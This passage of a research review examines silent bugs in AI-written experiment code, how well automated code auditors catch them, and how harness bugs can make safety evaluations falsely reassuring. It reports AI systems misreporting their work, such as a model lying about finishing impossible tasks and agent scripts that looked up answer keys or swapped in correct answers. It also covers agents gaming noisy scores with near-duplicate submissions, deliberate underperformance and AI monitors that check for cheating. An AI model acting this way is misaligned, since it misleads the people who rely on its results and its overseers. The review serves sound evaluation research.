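| D (stopped before the safety test) | 78 | 84, the median of the others | 81 |

Run D ranks first even though it was never tested for safety. If it had scored 60 on the safety test, its combined score would be 69 and it would rank last.

Nobody has piloted these audits at a leading AI company. They also test whether people understand the work, not whether it is correct. In a second fictional case, an engineer reruns an odd test, drops the first result and can't justify doing so. The team still passes because it can explain what it did. A real team in early 2024 could have explained how its code averaged the loss over micro-batches and passed despite the gradient-accumulation bug.

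### Are agents' mistakes harder for people to spot?

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, examine a plan to have AI agents do alignment research, which aims to make AI systems reliably act as people intend. They argue that the agents' research could be convincing but badly wrong even if no agent is trying to sabotage it.

**Some research is hard to judge.** The argument starts from tasks that have no clear criterion of success and that people judge with systematic errors, such as deciding what safety tests imply about how a new model will behave once people are using it. Bowkis and colleagues class writing experiment code as a task with clear criteria, so the argument doesn't automatically apply to silent bugs. But they also point out that apparently clear tasks contain many judgement calls, and an experiment without a test oracle is hard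 to check even if its code is simple.

We would have evidence for this premise if expert reviewers confidently approved work that later turned out to be wrong, and repeatedly missed the same kinds of mistake. The premise would be weaker if their verdicts usually agreed with results they had not seen.

If developers train agents to produce work that people approve of, the agents learn to avoid the mistakes that reviewers notice. This training doesn't discourage the mistakes that reviewers miss, so those remain.

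Suppose an agent makes 100 obvious errors and 100 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones. They catch 100 of the 200 errors. Training then cuts the obvious errors to 10 but doesn't reduce the subtle ones. Reviewers now catch only 19 of the 110 errors, so the share they catch falls from 50% to 17%. The number they miss falls only from 100 to 91, and 90 of those 91 are subtle.

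Reviewers now catch a much smaller share of the errors, but slightly fewer errors get past them than before. So this premise alone doesn't establish that reviewed AI research will contain more errors than human research, a possibility Bowkis and colleagues raise. That would happen only if training increased the number of subtle errors, or if agents already made more of them than people do.

Bowkis and colleagues support the premise with examples rather than experiments. They cite a finding that GPT-5.5 lied about completing impossible coding tasks in 29% of samples. This shows that agents can misreport their work, but the evaluators caught the lies.

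An experiment by Luo and colleagues is more relevant. They gave the AI Scientist five candidate projects and asked which it would report. With the original scores, it never chose the project with the worst training and validation results. When they swapped the test scores so that this project had the best one, the system chose it in 49% of 200 trials, even though its other results gave reason for doubt. But here a model was choosing between scores, whereas the premise is about people approving research.

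A direct test would compare versions of a model with different amounts of training on human approval. Each version would do tasks whose answers were known but hidden from the reviewers. The results would support the premise if reviewers caught a smaller share of the errors as training increased, and count against it if training reduced noticed and unnoticed errors by the same proportion. Planted bugs wouldn't work, because the experimenter decides how subtle they are. The result might also depend on how developers train agents to code. If the reward comes from automated tests, the remaining bugs should be ones the tests miss, which a person may still notice.

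**Agents may make mistakes that reviewers don't expect.** Reviewers learn where to look from the mistakes people make. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that names a file `scheming_test.py`, which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to do that, so a reviewer might not think to check file names.

To test this, researchers could give reviewers naturally occurring bugs of similar severity from agents and from people working on the same tasks, without saying who wrote what. If reviewers caught a smaller share of the agents' bugs, that would support the premise, and equal shares would weaken it. Strangeness might instead make mistakes easier to spot.

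Many of the agents' known bugs are mistakes that people also make, such as a variable stuck at its default, a leaking data split or a filter for the wrong group. This counts only somewhat against the premise, because the known bugs are the ones that somebody noticed.

AI reviewers might catch errors that people don't expect, unless the reviewers tend to miss the same things as the agents that wrote the code. Bowkis and colleagues warn that agents with shared weights and training data will tend to make related errors. Encouragingly, the AI systems that Litvak tested found partly different errors. But those errors were planted, so the result doesn't show whether a model would notice the mistakes it tends to make itself.

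## How well do automated code auditors find them?

An automated code auditor compares code with a description of what it should do, such as a function's specification or a whole paper, and flags faults. Most auditors are language models that read the code, and some also run it. Recent auditors catch nearly all the faults in some tests, but many also flag a large share of correct code.

### What an auditor does

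CrossAudit, which Dong tests in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), works in three steps:

1. Ordinary software runs fixed checks, such as whether each number in a report matches the file it came from.
2. A language model from a different company than the one whose model wrote the code reads the files. It lists problems and marks each as blocking or advisory.
3. Software combines the results. A failed check blocks the work, while a blocking problem from the model either blocks it or sends it to a person.

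Recall means little on its own, because an auditor that flags everything has a recall of 100%. Evaluating an auditor also requires its false-alarm rate, the share of correct items that it flags.

The fixed checks are reliable but narrow. In one experiment, they caught all 49 reports whose numbers disagreed with the results file or the log, but none of the 25 in which Dong had put the same wrong number in all three places. The model flagged 23 of those 25, usually after working out the value from the code. In one case, it calculated 1 where the report had 1,000.

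Rerunning the program also exposed most of these wrong numbers, because the code was correct. A silent bug makes the code itself produce the wrong number, so the auditor has to find the fault in the code.

### Scientific code with no tests

Dong tested an automated auditor on code written for SciCode, a benchmark that splits research problems into small steps and has numerical tests for each step, written by scientists. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the code. The auditor, GPT-5.6 Terra, received the description of each step and the code, but not the tests. It reviewed 81 programs that failed the tests and 150 that passed, eight times each. Dong counted a program as flagged if any of its eight reviews found a blocking problem.

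| Task given to the auditor | Readings | Faulty programs flagged | Correct programs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole problem | 8 | 87.7% | 68.7% |
| One step | 8 | 72.8% | 36.0% |
| One step | 1 | 61.7% | 19.8% |

At first the auditor's instructions presented the whole research problem as the task, although each program covered only one step. The auditor sometimes flagged a program for not solving the rest. Dong then rewrote the instructions to describe only that step, and false alarms fell by almost half. Recall also seemed to fall, but the evidence for this is weaker.

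Claude Haiku 4.5 also audited the programs it had written. Its recall was 46.9 points lower than GPT-5.6 Terra's under both sets of instructions. It may be worse at finding bugs in its own code, or it may just be a weaker auditor overall.

The two models missed 7 faulty programs in all sixteen readings (eight by each model) under the first instructions, and 19 under the second. Two AI raters judged that the description didn't determine the right answer in 4 of the 7 and 13 of the 19. For example, a step might ask for the standard deviation of 1, 2 and 3 without specifying the formula. Dividing by *n* gives 0.82 and dividing by *n* − 1 gives 1. An auditor can't know which one the test expects, however many times it reads the program.

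The labels are also imperfect. A separate expert audit of SciCode found tests that reject correct solutions, so some of the 81 "faulty" programs may be correct. Some flags on "correct" programs identified real differences between the code and the description.

On short general-purpose functions, the same auditor found a much smaller share of the bugs. Dong gave it 110 functions, also written by Claude Haiku 4.5, that had passed the tests visible to the model but failed hidden ones. One reading flagged 10.7% of them. Eight readings flagged 30.0%, along with 16.0% of correct functions. Adding a rule to "find what the visible tests do not cover" raised recall to 60.9% and the false alarm rate to 36.7%.

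Even these recall figures overstate how well the auditors do, because a flag counts when the auditor gives the wrong reason. In one reading for which Dong kept the full comments, the auditor commented on 9 of the 110 faulty functions and described the actual failure in only 5 to 7.

### Planted errors in an astrophysics toolkit

*A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (Zhou, 2026) presents agents that analyse data from an X-ray telescope and write the tools they need. Each new tool must pass automatic checks, including its own tests, and then a code review by a model from another company. Zhou planted 65 defects in the toolkit and also submitted 69 changes without a planted defect.

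The automatic checks stopped 18 of the 65 defects. The reviewer, GPT-5.6 Sol, stopped 46 of the other 47, a recall of 98%. But it also rejected 40 of the 69 sound changes, a false-alarm rate of 58%.

The planted errors included a polarization angle with the wrong sign, a mix-up of degrees and radians, and energy bins shifted by half their width. Zhou planted each of these twice, once with a test that exposed the error and once with a test that missed it. A sign error and a test that misses it might look like this:

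```python
def polarization_angle(q, u):
    return 0.5 * np.degrees(np.arctan2(-u, q))    # should be u, not -u

assert polarization_angle(1.0, 0.0) == 0.0        # passes
```

The test uses an angle of zero, which is the same with either sign, so it misses the error that would turn 30 degrees into −30. It would also miss a mix-up of degrees and radians.

Fifteen of the planted defects gave wrong results that their tests missed. The AI reviewer stopped all 15, while the automatic checks stopped none. However, Zhou had taken 11 of the 15 from objections that the AI reviewer raised during earlier work, so the list favours errors that an AI reviewer can detect.

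Zhou compared eight models as reviewers. They caught between 31 and 46 of the 47 defects that reached them and rejected between 0 and 40 (58%) of the 69 sound changes. The three GPT models caught the most defects and rejected the most sound changes. All 113 of their false rejections included a complaint that the tests were inadequate, and most of their objections were about real weaknesses, so the 58% rate is partly due to strictness rather than mistakes.

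The project also had a natural silent bug in human-written code. An indexing error left out one of the telescope's three detectors, and the same code added uncertainties where it should have added variances. Combining uncertainties of 3 and 4 that way gives 7 instead of √(3² + 4²) = 5. A person reported the bug. The automatic checks and the reviewer examine new tools, and this code was already in the trusted part of the toolkit.

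### Comparing papers with their code

*SCICOQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) tested whether models can find mismatches between a paper's described method and its code. The dataset now has 92 real mismatches, reported in GitHub issues or in attempts to reproduce papers, and 543 synthetic ones. In one real case, the paper described scaling and shifting a network's signal by learned amounts, but the code first squeezed both amounts into the range from 0 to 1, so the shift could never be negative.

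Each of 22 models received a paper and its code and listed the mismatches it found between them. The best two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, found 46.7% of the real mismatches. Models had the most trouble when the code did something important that the paper left out. A step that appears in the paper but not in the code is easier to find, because the auditor can search the code for the step the paper describes.

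There were few false alarms. For 20 papers, Baumgärtner and Gurevych checked by hand the mismatches that three of the models reported. They combined the valid ones with those already known, which gave 129 in total:

| Model | Real mismatches found | False alarms | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66 | 9 | 88.0% | 51.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53 | 3 | 94.6% | 41.1% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 72 | 31 | 69.9% | 55.8% |

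True recall is probably lower, because the 129 mismatches can't include any that everyone missed. These models are old, and newer ones may do better. The dataset deliberately excludes ordinary bugs, so it covers silent bugs only when they make the code contradict the paper.

Newer models do much better than older ones on another benchmark. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) introduces CRED, a classification of errors in research on the effects of government policies, developed for a project that had generated 1,000 economics papers with AI. When a paper contained a single error, the first reasoning models found it roughly 30% of the time. About 18 months later, by February 2026, the best models found it about 83% of the time, and in July Codex 5.6 Sol reached 99%.

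CRED covers research errors in general, so the 99% figure doesn't measure recall on silent bugs in code. Recall also falls when a paper has more than one error, and a buggy project may well have several. The precision test used an earlier model, Codex 5.5, so there is no false-alarm figure for the model that reached 99%. The models' stated confidence was too unreliable to use for deciding which papers a person could skip.

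### Reading or running?

*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a preprint by Rehaan Ahmad, Samuel Schmidgall and colleagues on an experiment that compared ways of checking AI agents' work. For twelve weeks, 936 agents from 35 laboratories wrote studies and reviewed one another, and one laboratory's agents founded a journal.

According to Maier, the journal's AI referees, who read only the text, caught the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts (69%), but they also raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions (62.5%). The corrected versions disclosed the limitation, and the referees couldn't distinguish a disclosed limitation from a hidden flaw. None of 21 text-only judging setups passed a basic test that scrambled the words in some of the text.

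When the referees were unavailable, the agent editing the journal read the code of three submissions itself and found a serious problem in each within 15 minutes. One script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer, and another looked up the answer key. After the editor's warning, a different agent checked its own code and found that benchmark answers had leaked into its experiment. Without the leak, its accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

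A guest editor turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts that tested them on the studies' data. The main conclusion failed in 77 of the 156 tests of major criticisms (49%) and in 24 of the 120 tests of minor ones (20%). Running code therefore showed which criticisms undermined a study's main conclusion. The experiment doesn't measure this method's recall, because the scripts tested only for flaws the referees had suspected.

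In Dong's work with data, the auditor read tables of 120 rows, some with planted faults. It flagged none of the 20 tables with duplicated rows, though a simple program caught them all. It also missed all 20 tables in which Dong had shuffled some of the values to be predicted. But it caught 18 tables with mixed units or swapped columns that the program missed. Its explanation for flagging one of them was that three atoms whose radii spanned 135 picometres couldn't have an average radius of 1.6.

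### Do planted bugs stand in for natural ones?

Many tests of auditors use planted bugs because the experimenter knows where they are. If planted bugs are easier to find than bugs that agents introduce by accident, these tests overstate recall.

*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) directly compares accidental faults with inserted ones. It has 114 pairs of correct and faulty modules in Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. Language models made 97 of the faults by accident while writing code, and people inserted the other 17. Twelve models read one module at a time, along with its specification, and judged whether it was correct.

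For 42 of the designs, Mahmud also tested a version with a planted bug, made by changing a single operator. The models missed 28 of 504 natural bugs (5.6%) and 9 of 504 planted ones (1.8%). Both bugs in each pair came from the same design and specification, so differences between designs can't explain the gap. Mahmud suggests that natural bugs are harder to spot because they sit in code that a model wrote to look right, whereas a swapped operator stands out.

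Both miss rates are low, perhaps because Mahmud removed tasks with incomplete specifications. Experiment code rarely has a complete specification. Over all 114 pairs, the models missed bugs 59 times but rejected correct modules 325 times. Some misunderstood Verilog, and others added requirements that weren't in the specification. Claude Haiku 5.5 did much better than most, missing 3.5% of bugs and rejecting 1.8% of correct modules.

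Making GPT-4.1 give its reasons before its verdict raised its accuracy from 70% to 86%, mostly by reducing false alarms. Taking a majority vote over five answers from the same model didn't help, because the model usually gave the same verdict every time.

Dong found a much larger gap between planted and natural bugs. The auditor flagged 90 of 92 functions with planted bugs but only 33 of the 110 with natural ones. This comparison is less reliable because the two sets of functions came from different programming problems. Many of the natural bugs also involved behaviour that the specification did not define.

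In SciCoQA, GPT-5 found 70.0% of the synthetic mismatches, while no model found more than 46.7% of the real ones. GPT-5 had generated the synthetic mismatches, which probably helped it. Across all 22 models, though, recall on the two sets was closely correlated (r = 0.94). Synthetic mismatches may therefore be good for ranking auditors, even if recall on them overstates how many real mismatches each auditor finds.

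Measured recall also depends on the mix of errors in the test. Suppose an auditor catches 95% of sign errors and 30% of wrong choices about details the description left open. If a test contains equal numbers of both, recall is 62.5%. If a tenth of natural bugs are sign errors and the rest are wrong choices of this kind, recall on natural bugs is 0.1 × 95% + 0.9 × 30% = 36.5%. Litvak proposes weighting planted errors by how often each type occurs in a random sample of papers, but notes that nobody knows those frequencies.

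### Fifty faults in a thousand functions

Most functions in a typical project are correct, so even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than real finds. Suppose a project has 1,000 functions, 50 of them faulty, and an auditor has 90% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate. It flags 45 of the 50 faulty functions and 95 of the 950 correct ones, so 32% of its 140 flags are real.

If *p* is the share of functions with a fault, *r* the recall and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

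precision = *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

The table applies this formula to rates from the studies above, again with 50 faults in 1,000 items.

| Auditor | Recall | False-alarm rate | Real flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical | 90% | 10% | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| Dong, SciCode, one reading | 61.7% | 19.8% | 31 | 188 | 14% |
| Dong, SciCode, eight readings | 72.8% | 36.0% | 36 | 342 | 10% |
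| Zhou, GPT-5.6 Sol | 98% | 58% | 49 | 551 | 8% |
| Mahmud, Claude Haiku 5.5 | 96.5% | 1.8% | 48 | 17 | 74% |

The rows can't be used to rank the auditors, because each study used different code and different faults. In the two SciCode rows, which are comparable, seven more readings find about five more faults but add about 154 false alarms.

Precision also depends on how common faults are. If 200 of the 1,000 functions were faulty, the hypothetical auditor would raise 180 real flags and 80 false ones, for a precision of 69%. FabScore's precision of 98.6% comes from papers in which faults were common, and it could be lower on papers with fewer faults.

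An auditor with 32% precision can still save a lot of work. If a person checks the 140 functions it flagged out of 1,000, they find 45 faulty ones, while they would find about 7 by checking 140 at random. Only 5 of the 860 functions it didn't flag are faulty.

False alarms do more harm when they stop the work automatically. If a project uses ten correct functions and each has an independent 10% chance of a false alarm, there is about a 65% chance that at least one will be flagged (1 − 0.9¹⁰). In Zhou's pipeline, a coding agent gets five attempts to satisfy the checks and the reviewer. In 3 of 10 trials with Claude Sonnet 5, the agent used all five without resolving every objection.

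An auditor can reduce false alarms by reporting only its highest-confidence flags, but this may leave out real bugs. If the hypothetical auditor reported only 20 of its 140 flags and 18 were real bugs, its precision would rise to 90% but its recall would fall to 36%. Kwon (2026), in *We Fixed the Scorer First*, argues that precision means little unless the auditor also reports what it discarded.

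Kwon also shows that a small test can mislead. Three versions of Kwon's AI code reviewer and one outside tool each searched eight cases for planted defects three times, and found them in between 9 and 22 of the 24 attempts. A version that read the code twice found 22, compared with 14 for a version that read it once. This difference looks significant if the 24 results are treated as independent (p = 0.017), but three attempts at the same case tend to give the same result, and an analysis by case gives p = 0.0625. Two versions with identical first-round prompts found 15 and 20 defects in that round, so a gap of five can arise without a change to the prompt.

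## How can a silent bug hide a danger in a safety experiment?

Before a new model is released, developers and government institutes test whether it could help someone do serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or making a biological weapon. A low score on such a dangerous-capability test is reassuring, but many silent bugs lower scores and can therefore make a dangerous model look safe.

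### When zero is the reassuring answer

Suppose an agent is being tested on whether it can break into a practice server, but the harness's scanning tool always returns an empty list. The agent finds nothing to attack and scores zero. It would also score zero if it broke in but the parser couldn't read its report. Similarly, in an experiment on a model's internals, a steering vector will have no measured effect if the code never applies it to the model.

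A null result is a finding of no detectable effect or ability, and it is false if the effect or ability exists. On an ordinary benchmark, a team that expected 60% and got 0% would look for a bug. In a dangerous-capability test, the team may have hoped for zero, and zero is easy to believe because many models really can't do the task. A high score could delay a release, so somebody will probably check it. There is little direct evidence of how much less checking reassuring results get, but teams have less incentive to check them.

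AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, has warned that bugs sometimes stop agents from solving tasks, so pass rates alone could underestimate what a model can do. A model that underperforms on purpose can produce the same low score.

Some safety experiments measure good behaviour instead of dangerous abilities, which reverses the effect of a bug:

| What the experiment measures | A bug lowers the score | A bug raises the score |
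|---|---|---|
| A dangerous ability | False reassurance | False alarm |
| A harmful tendency, such as bias | False reassurance | False alarm |
| Safe behaviour | False alarm | False reassurance |
| The benefit of a safety method | A useful method looks useless | A useless method looks useful |

For example, a team might train a model to refuse dangerous requests. If a bug makes the trained model return empty replies, the model will never give a harmful answer, and the training will look like a complete success. If a different bug keeps the training from changing the model, the team may abandon a method that works.

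### How much should a null result reassure?

Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 30% chance that a model has a dangerous ability. A working test detects the ability in 90% of the models that have it and gives no false positives. Out of 1,000 such models, 300 have the ability, and the test misses 30 of them. It also finds nothing in the 700 models without the ability. So after a null result, the chance that the model has the ability is 30/730, or about 4%.

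Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the test has a bug that forces a null result whatever the model can do. Of the 300 capable models, 30 get a broken test and score zero. The other 270 get a working test, which misses 27. That makes 57 false null results and 700 true ones, so the chance that a model with a null result has the ability is 57/757, or about 7.5%.

If *p* is the prior probability of the ability, *d* the detection rate of a working test and *b* the probability of a bug, then a capable model gets a null result with probability

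*m* = *b* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *d*),

and the probability of the ability after a null result is

*pm* / (*pm* + 1 − *p*).

| Chance of a bug that forces a null | Chance of the ability after a null result |
|---|---|
| 0% | 4.1% |
| 10% | 7.5% |
| 50% | 19.1% |
| 100% | 30.0% |

When a bug is likely, improving other parts of the test doesn't help much. Suppose a test gives a null result and the chance of a bug is 50%. Raising the detection rate of a working test from 90% to 99% would only lower the chance that the model has the dangerous ability from 19.1% to 17.8%. If the test is broken, running it again would just produce another null result.

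A positive control does help. It is a case with a known effect, run to check that the experiment can detect that effect. For a hacking test, the control could be a script that carries out a known solution through the same tools and scoring code. A bug that forces every result to zero would make the control fail. If the control passes, that bug is ruled out, and the chance that the model has the ability falls back to 4.1%. If the control fails, the model's null result is not evidence either way, and the chance is still 30%.

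A control only rules out bugs that would affect it. For example, a script that submits a one-word answer won't expose a parser that fails on long answers. Suppose the control would miss half of the possible bugs. If the chance of a bug was 10% beforehand, a passed control lowers the chance that the model has the ability from 7.5% to 5.9%. If the chance of a bug was 50%, a passed control lowers the chance of the ability from 19.1% to 14.6%.

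The chance of a bug is the hardest number to estimate. The audits of AI-written papers don't provide it, because they mostly counted mismatches between papers and code.

### The pronoun "I" as an answer

A parser in *Safety Under Scaffolding* made one way of running a model look much less capable than another. David Gringras, who conducted the study, compared several software frameworks for building agents. One test asked two-option questions about facts, such as whether the model uses a technique called self-attention. The parser looked for a capital letter standing alone, which it took to be the answer:

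```python
reply = "I can determine that the answer is B."
re.search(r"\b([A-Z])\b", reply).group(1)     # "I"
re.search(r"\b([A-E])\b", reply).group(1)     # "B", after the fix
```

Replies in the CrewAI framework were typically a single letter, so the parser read them correctly. In the OpenAI Agents SDK, replies averaged 765 characters and often began with "I", which the parser counted as a wrong answer. The apparent gap between the two frameworks was 48 percentage points, but it fell to 15 after Gringras restricted the parser to the letters A to E. The corrected parser would still misread "A closer look suggests B" as an answer of A.

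This control test measured recall of harmless facts. If the questions had tested knowledge of biological weapons, the same bug would have made models in the wordier framework look safer.

Gringras's main scoring code already checked that the extracted letter was one of the options. The faulty parser was in a later scorer, which Gringras produced under more time pressure. Gringras's reanalysis of the study's results under many combinations of analytical choices did not reveal the bug, but reading the raw replies next to their scores did.

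The answer options missing from some of the study's prompts, mentioned earlier, caused a false alarm. They came from a bias test and included "unknown", the cautious answer. All four models chose "unknown" 0% of the time in all three frameworks, so the frameworks appeared to make the models much more biased.

Gringras built the evaluation software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, and the paper does not say whether a person or a model wrote the faulty lines.

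Even with a working parser, researchers must decide how to handle replies it can't read. With Gemini 3 Pro, a common agent setup called ReAct appeared to reduce safety by 1.6 points when unreadable replies counted as unsafe, but to improve it by 0.6 points when Gringras left them out. Readers who saw only one of these numbers couldn't tell that the direction of the effect depended on how unreadable replies were handled.

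### Misreading a bias test

The bias test was BBQ (Bias Benchmark for QA). A typical question describes two people from different social groups and asks which one did something. In the ambiguous version, the text doesn't give enough information to decide, so the right answer is "unknown". The scoring code has to identify which option means "unknown" and which one matches the stereotype.

LM Eval, a popular open-source harness, hard-coded the positions of the "unknown" answers. *Towards Evaluation Engineering* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that when someone used it on a dataset that arranged the answers differently, it misclassified more than 8,000 answers without an error message. Counting a person's name as "unknown" made a biased model look cautious, and the reverse error made a cautious model look biased. The paper doesn't report which error was more common or who wrote the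 code.

The case comes from a study of 57 harnesses that sorted 16,560 problems reported by users and developers. Faulty algorithms caused 25.9% of the problems at the scoring stage. In another example from the study, LM Eval gave a model nearly perfect scores on every summarising task in a benchmark, and a user discovered the bug only by comparing the scores with published ones. Both LM Eval bugs are in public code that many research groups share, so one wrong line can affect many papers.

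*Adaptive Triggering for Bias Correction in LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a related bug that definitely caused a script to underestimate bias. The script identified the stereotyped answer by comparing two fields in the BBQ files. For some questions, one field contained a nationality such as "British" and the other a region such as "Europe", so the comparison found no match. In the affected categories, the script could not identify the stereotyped answer for 17–50% of questions.

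This could hide a strong bias. Suppose a model gives 100 answers that each name one of the two people, and 70 match the stereotype. With no bias, about 50 would. If the script fails to identify the stereotyped answer in 30% of cases and counts those as unbiased, it finds only 0.7 × 70 = 49 stereotyped answers, and the model appears unbiased.

The researchers compared their code with the official files, corrected the matching and counted how many questions still had no stereotyped answer. They also read a sample of the matched questions, because the count would also be zero if the script picked the wrong option for every question.

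### Six bugs in a simulated emergency department

*HealthCraft* (Dent, 2026) tested AI agents in a simulated emergency department, where they look up records, order treatment and arrange transfers. Each task has a list of requirements. An agent's reward is the share it meets, or zero if it fails any safety-critical requirement. After circulating some results, Dent found six bugs in the harness, fixed them and ran the models again.

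| | Average reward before | Average reward after | Fully passed before | Fully passed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.730 | 0.634 | 26.8% | 24.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.264 | 0.546 | 4.6% | 12.6% |

Claude was ahead both times, although Dent describes this as a "re-ordering" of the models. Claude's lead in average reward shrank from 0.466 to 0.088.

Three of the bugs involved the tools, and Dent thinks they mainly lowered GPT-5.4's score. GPT-5.4 used the parameter names exactly as documented, while Claude changed its commands after seeing an error message. Because a high score in HealthCraft means safe care, these bugs would have made GPT-5.4 look more dangerous to patients than it was.

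A bug in the scoring code mostly had the opposite effect. The code ignored some details of the agents' actions, and a bug of this kind could accept an order for any antibiotic when a specific one was required. When Dent rescored the old runs with the corrected code, 602 verdicts changed from satisfied to unsatisfied, and only nine changed the other way.

Another bug was in the code that loaded medical knowledge. If the full collection of 370 conditions was unavailable, the program silently continued with only five. Dent fixed all six bugs together without testing them separately, so we can't tell how much each one contributed. The paper doesn't say whether a person or an AI wrote the harness.

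Dent later added ten tasks in which the right decision is to hold back, for example by not ordering a brain scan for a patient with a minor head injury. In a pilot, agents met 96.2% of the requirements not to do something. An agent that does nothing meets all of them, and so does an agent whose ordering tool is broken. Any test that counts the absence of a harmful action as success has this problem, unless it also shows that the agent could have taken the action.

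Correcting for a broken tool can create a new bug. The simulator rejected valid orders for blood products, so Dent wrote a rule for a separate check that gave agents credit for trying. The first version accepted any error message as proof of an attempt, so it also gave credit to an agent whose orders were all invalid because they left out a required field. Dent then limited the rule to errors that the simulator caused.

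### What the logs show

A score of zero doesn't show whether the model failed or the test was broken, but a transcript of the run often does. According to AISI's *assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, a transcript contains the task, the model's reasoning, its tool calls and what the tools returned.

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) collects problems that researchers found by analyzing logs. In some benchmarks, errors in using tools accounted for more than 50% of failed tasks, and adding missing tools often improved performance by over 10%. Not every tool error is a bug in the harness, because an agent can also fail to use a working tool correctly.

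Scoring faults also made models look less capable than they were. A bug in HCAST, a set of software tasks from the evaluation group METR, caused a 16% underestimate of Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance. In CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, overly strict limits on numerical answers caused a 17% underestimate of Claude Opus 4.5's performance.

Kirgis and colleagues also examined τ-Bench Airline, in which an agent handles requests from simulated airline customers. They found faults in 25 of its 50 tasks. In nine, the expected answer contradicted the airline policy that the agent had to follow, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the scoring. On average, agents solved 20.8% of all 50 tasks in five out of five attempts, compared with 40.0% of the 25 sound tasks, which implies an average of about 1.6% on the faulty ones.

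Some of that increase comes from their starting with tasks that almost no agent could solve. Removing those would raise the average even if nothing was wrong with them. They checked every suspect task by hand, so the faults they found are more likely to be real. But a search that starts from low scores won't find many faults that make tasks too easy, so it can't show whether those are more common than faults that make tasks too hard.

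Logs can also show that a model never attempted a task. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) report in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* that AISI audited 6,390 transcripts and found one model that had refused about 30% of its tasks. The model sent its refusals through the tool for submitting answers. If such a model solved 60% of the tasks it attempted, its pass rate would be 42%. That rate would be a fair measure of how often the model helps, but it would understate what the model could do if someone found a way around the refusals.

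People can't read every log of a large evaluation. Mohl and colleagues calculated how many logs a reader needs to check to be fairly confident that a flaw affects fewer than 5% of runs. If the flaw affects at least 5% of runs and the reader notices it in 80% of the logs where it appears, each log has at least a 4% chance of revealing it. The chance of reading 75 logs without finding it is then at most 0.96⁷⁵, or about 5%. An AI reader that notices the flaw in only half of the logs where it appears would have to read about 120.

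They also tested AI readers on logs from several benchmarks. Broken tools and environments, which are the flaws most likely to cause a false null, were the hardest to detect. GPT-5.4 found 74% of the cases that people had confirmed, but its F1 score of 0.27 implies that only about one in six of the problems it flagged was real. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 17% and had an F1 score of 0.14. Commands often fail in normal work, and the models often could not distinguish the failures that the benchmark's designers had intended from the others. In CORE-Bench, for instance, missing software is intended because installing it is part of the task.

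A transcript may also end before the scoring begins. In the case of the pronoun "I", the transcript would show a correct answer and no sign of an error. Kirgis and colleagues therefore recommend logging the scoring code's input and output.

### When agents run the safety research

No published case seems to show an AI agent's bug causing a false null result in a dangerous-capability test. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because a false null looks like good news and developers don't publish all the code and logs behind their tests. The HCAST bug comes close, since HCAST measures how well agents work on their own. But Kirgis and colleagues don't say who wrote the scoring code, and the bug lowered the score without reducing it to zero.

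Agents already do safety research in which such a bug could matter. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had an agent design and run all the experiments in a study of whether models can control what they write in their reasoning. Some safety plans rely on reading that reasoning for signs of bad intentions, so it is reassuring if models have little control over it. The agent found that a steering vector raised one model's compliance with unfamiliar instructions about the format of its reasoning from 1.6% to 14.3%, about as much as extra training did.

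If the vector had never reached the model, compliance would have stayed at about 1.6%, and the study might have reported that steering doesn't give models this control. The people at Redwood checked the design and baselines but did not review the code in detail. They had an AI reviewer look at the code and confirmed that the code reproduced some of the reported results. Reproducing the results wouldn't expose a silent bug, but Redwood released the code so that others could check it.

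The study also found that a simpler vector had no effect on the unfamiliar instructions. This null result is less likely to be due to a bug if the same code handled both vectors, because two comparisons then serve as positive controls. The simpler vector had some effect on the kinds of instruction used to make it, so it was reaching the model. The other vector worked on the unfamiliar instructions, so the experiment could detect an effect there.

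Arcadia Impact, another safety organisation, has analysed the logs of its automated research. Teams of four to six Claude agents worked for about 16 hours on each task and produced a couple of hundred submissions. During a run, the researchers copied the agents' conversations and asked the copies what they were working on. One researcher thought a run had gone well until this questioning revealed that an agent had submitted more than ten nearly identical solutions to benefit from noise in the score. Picking the best of many noisy scores can make a safety method look better than it is.

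In another run, the agents had to give a model a hidden behaviour that would survive further training. Their methods reached the top score almost immediately, so the test could no longer separate good methods from bad. The agents noticed and built harder tests. If they had stopped at the top score, they could have reported, on very little evidence, that a method was robust.

Arcadia's questions are good for finding out what an agent is trying to do. They are less suited to finding silent bugs, because an agent that doesn't know about a bug can honestly describe a sensible experiment.

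In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner used AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to look for training methods that reduce problems such as deception and compliance with harmful requests. Before a method could run, one AI monitor checked its code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on test data, and another rejected the method if the code differed materially from the agent's description. Any later edit to the code required a new approval, and a separate program did the scoring.

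These checks cover cheating and mismatches between a method's description and its code, so a mistake that appears in both could still pass. The experiment partly guards against false successes by disqualifying any method that clearly damages the model's general abilities. For example, a model that returned only empty replies would never comply with a harmful request, but it would fail the tests of mathematics and general knowledge.

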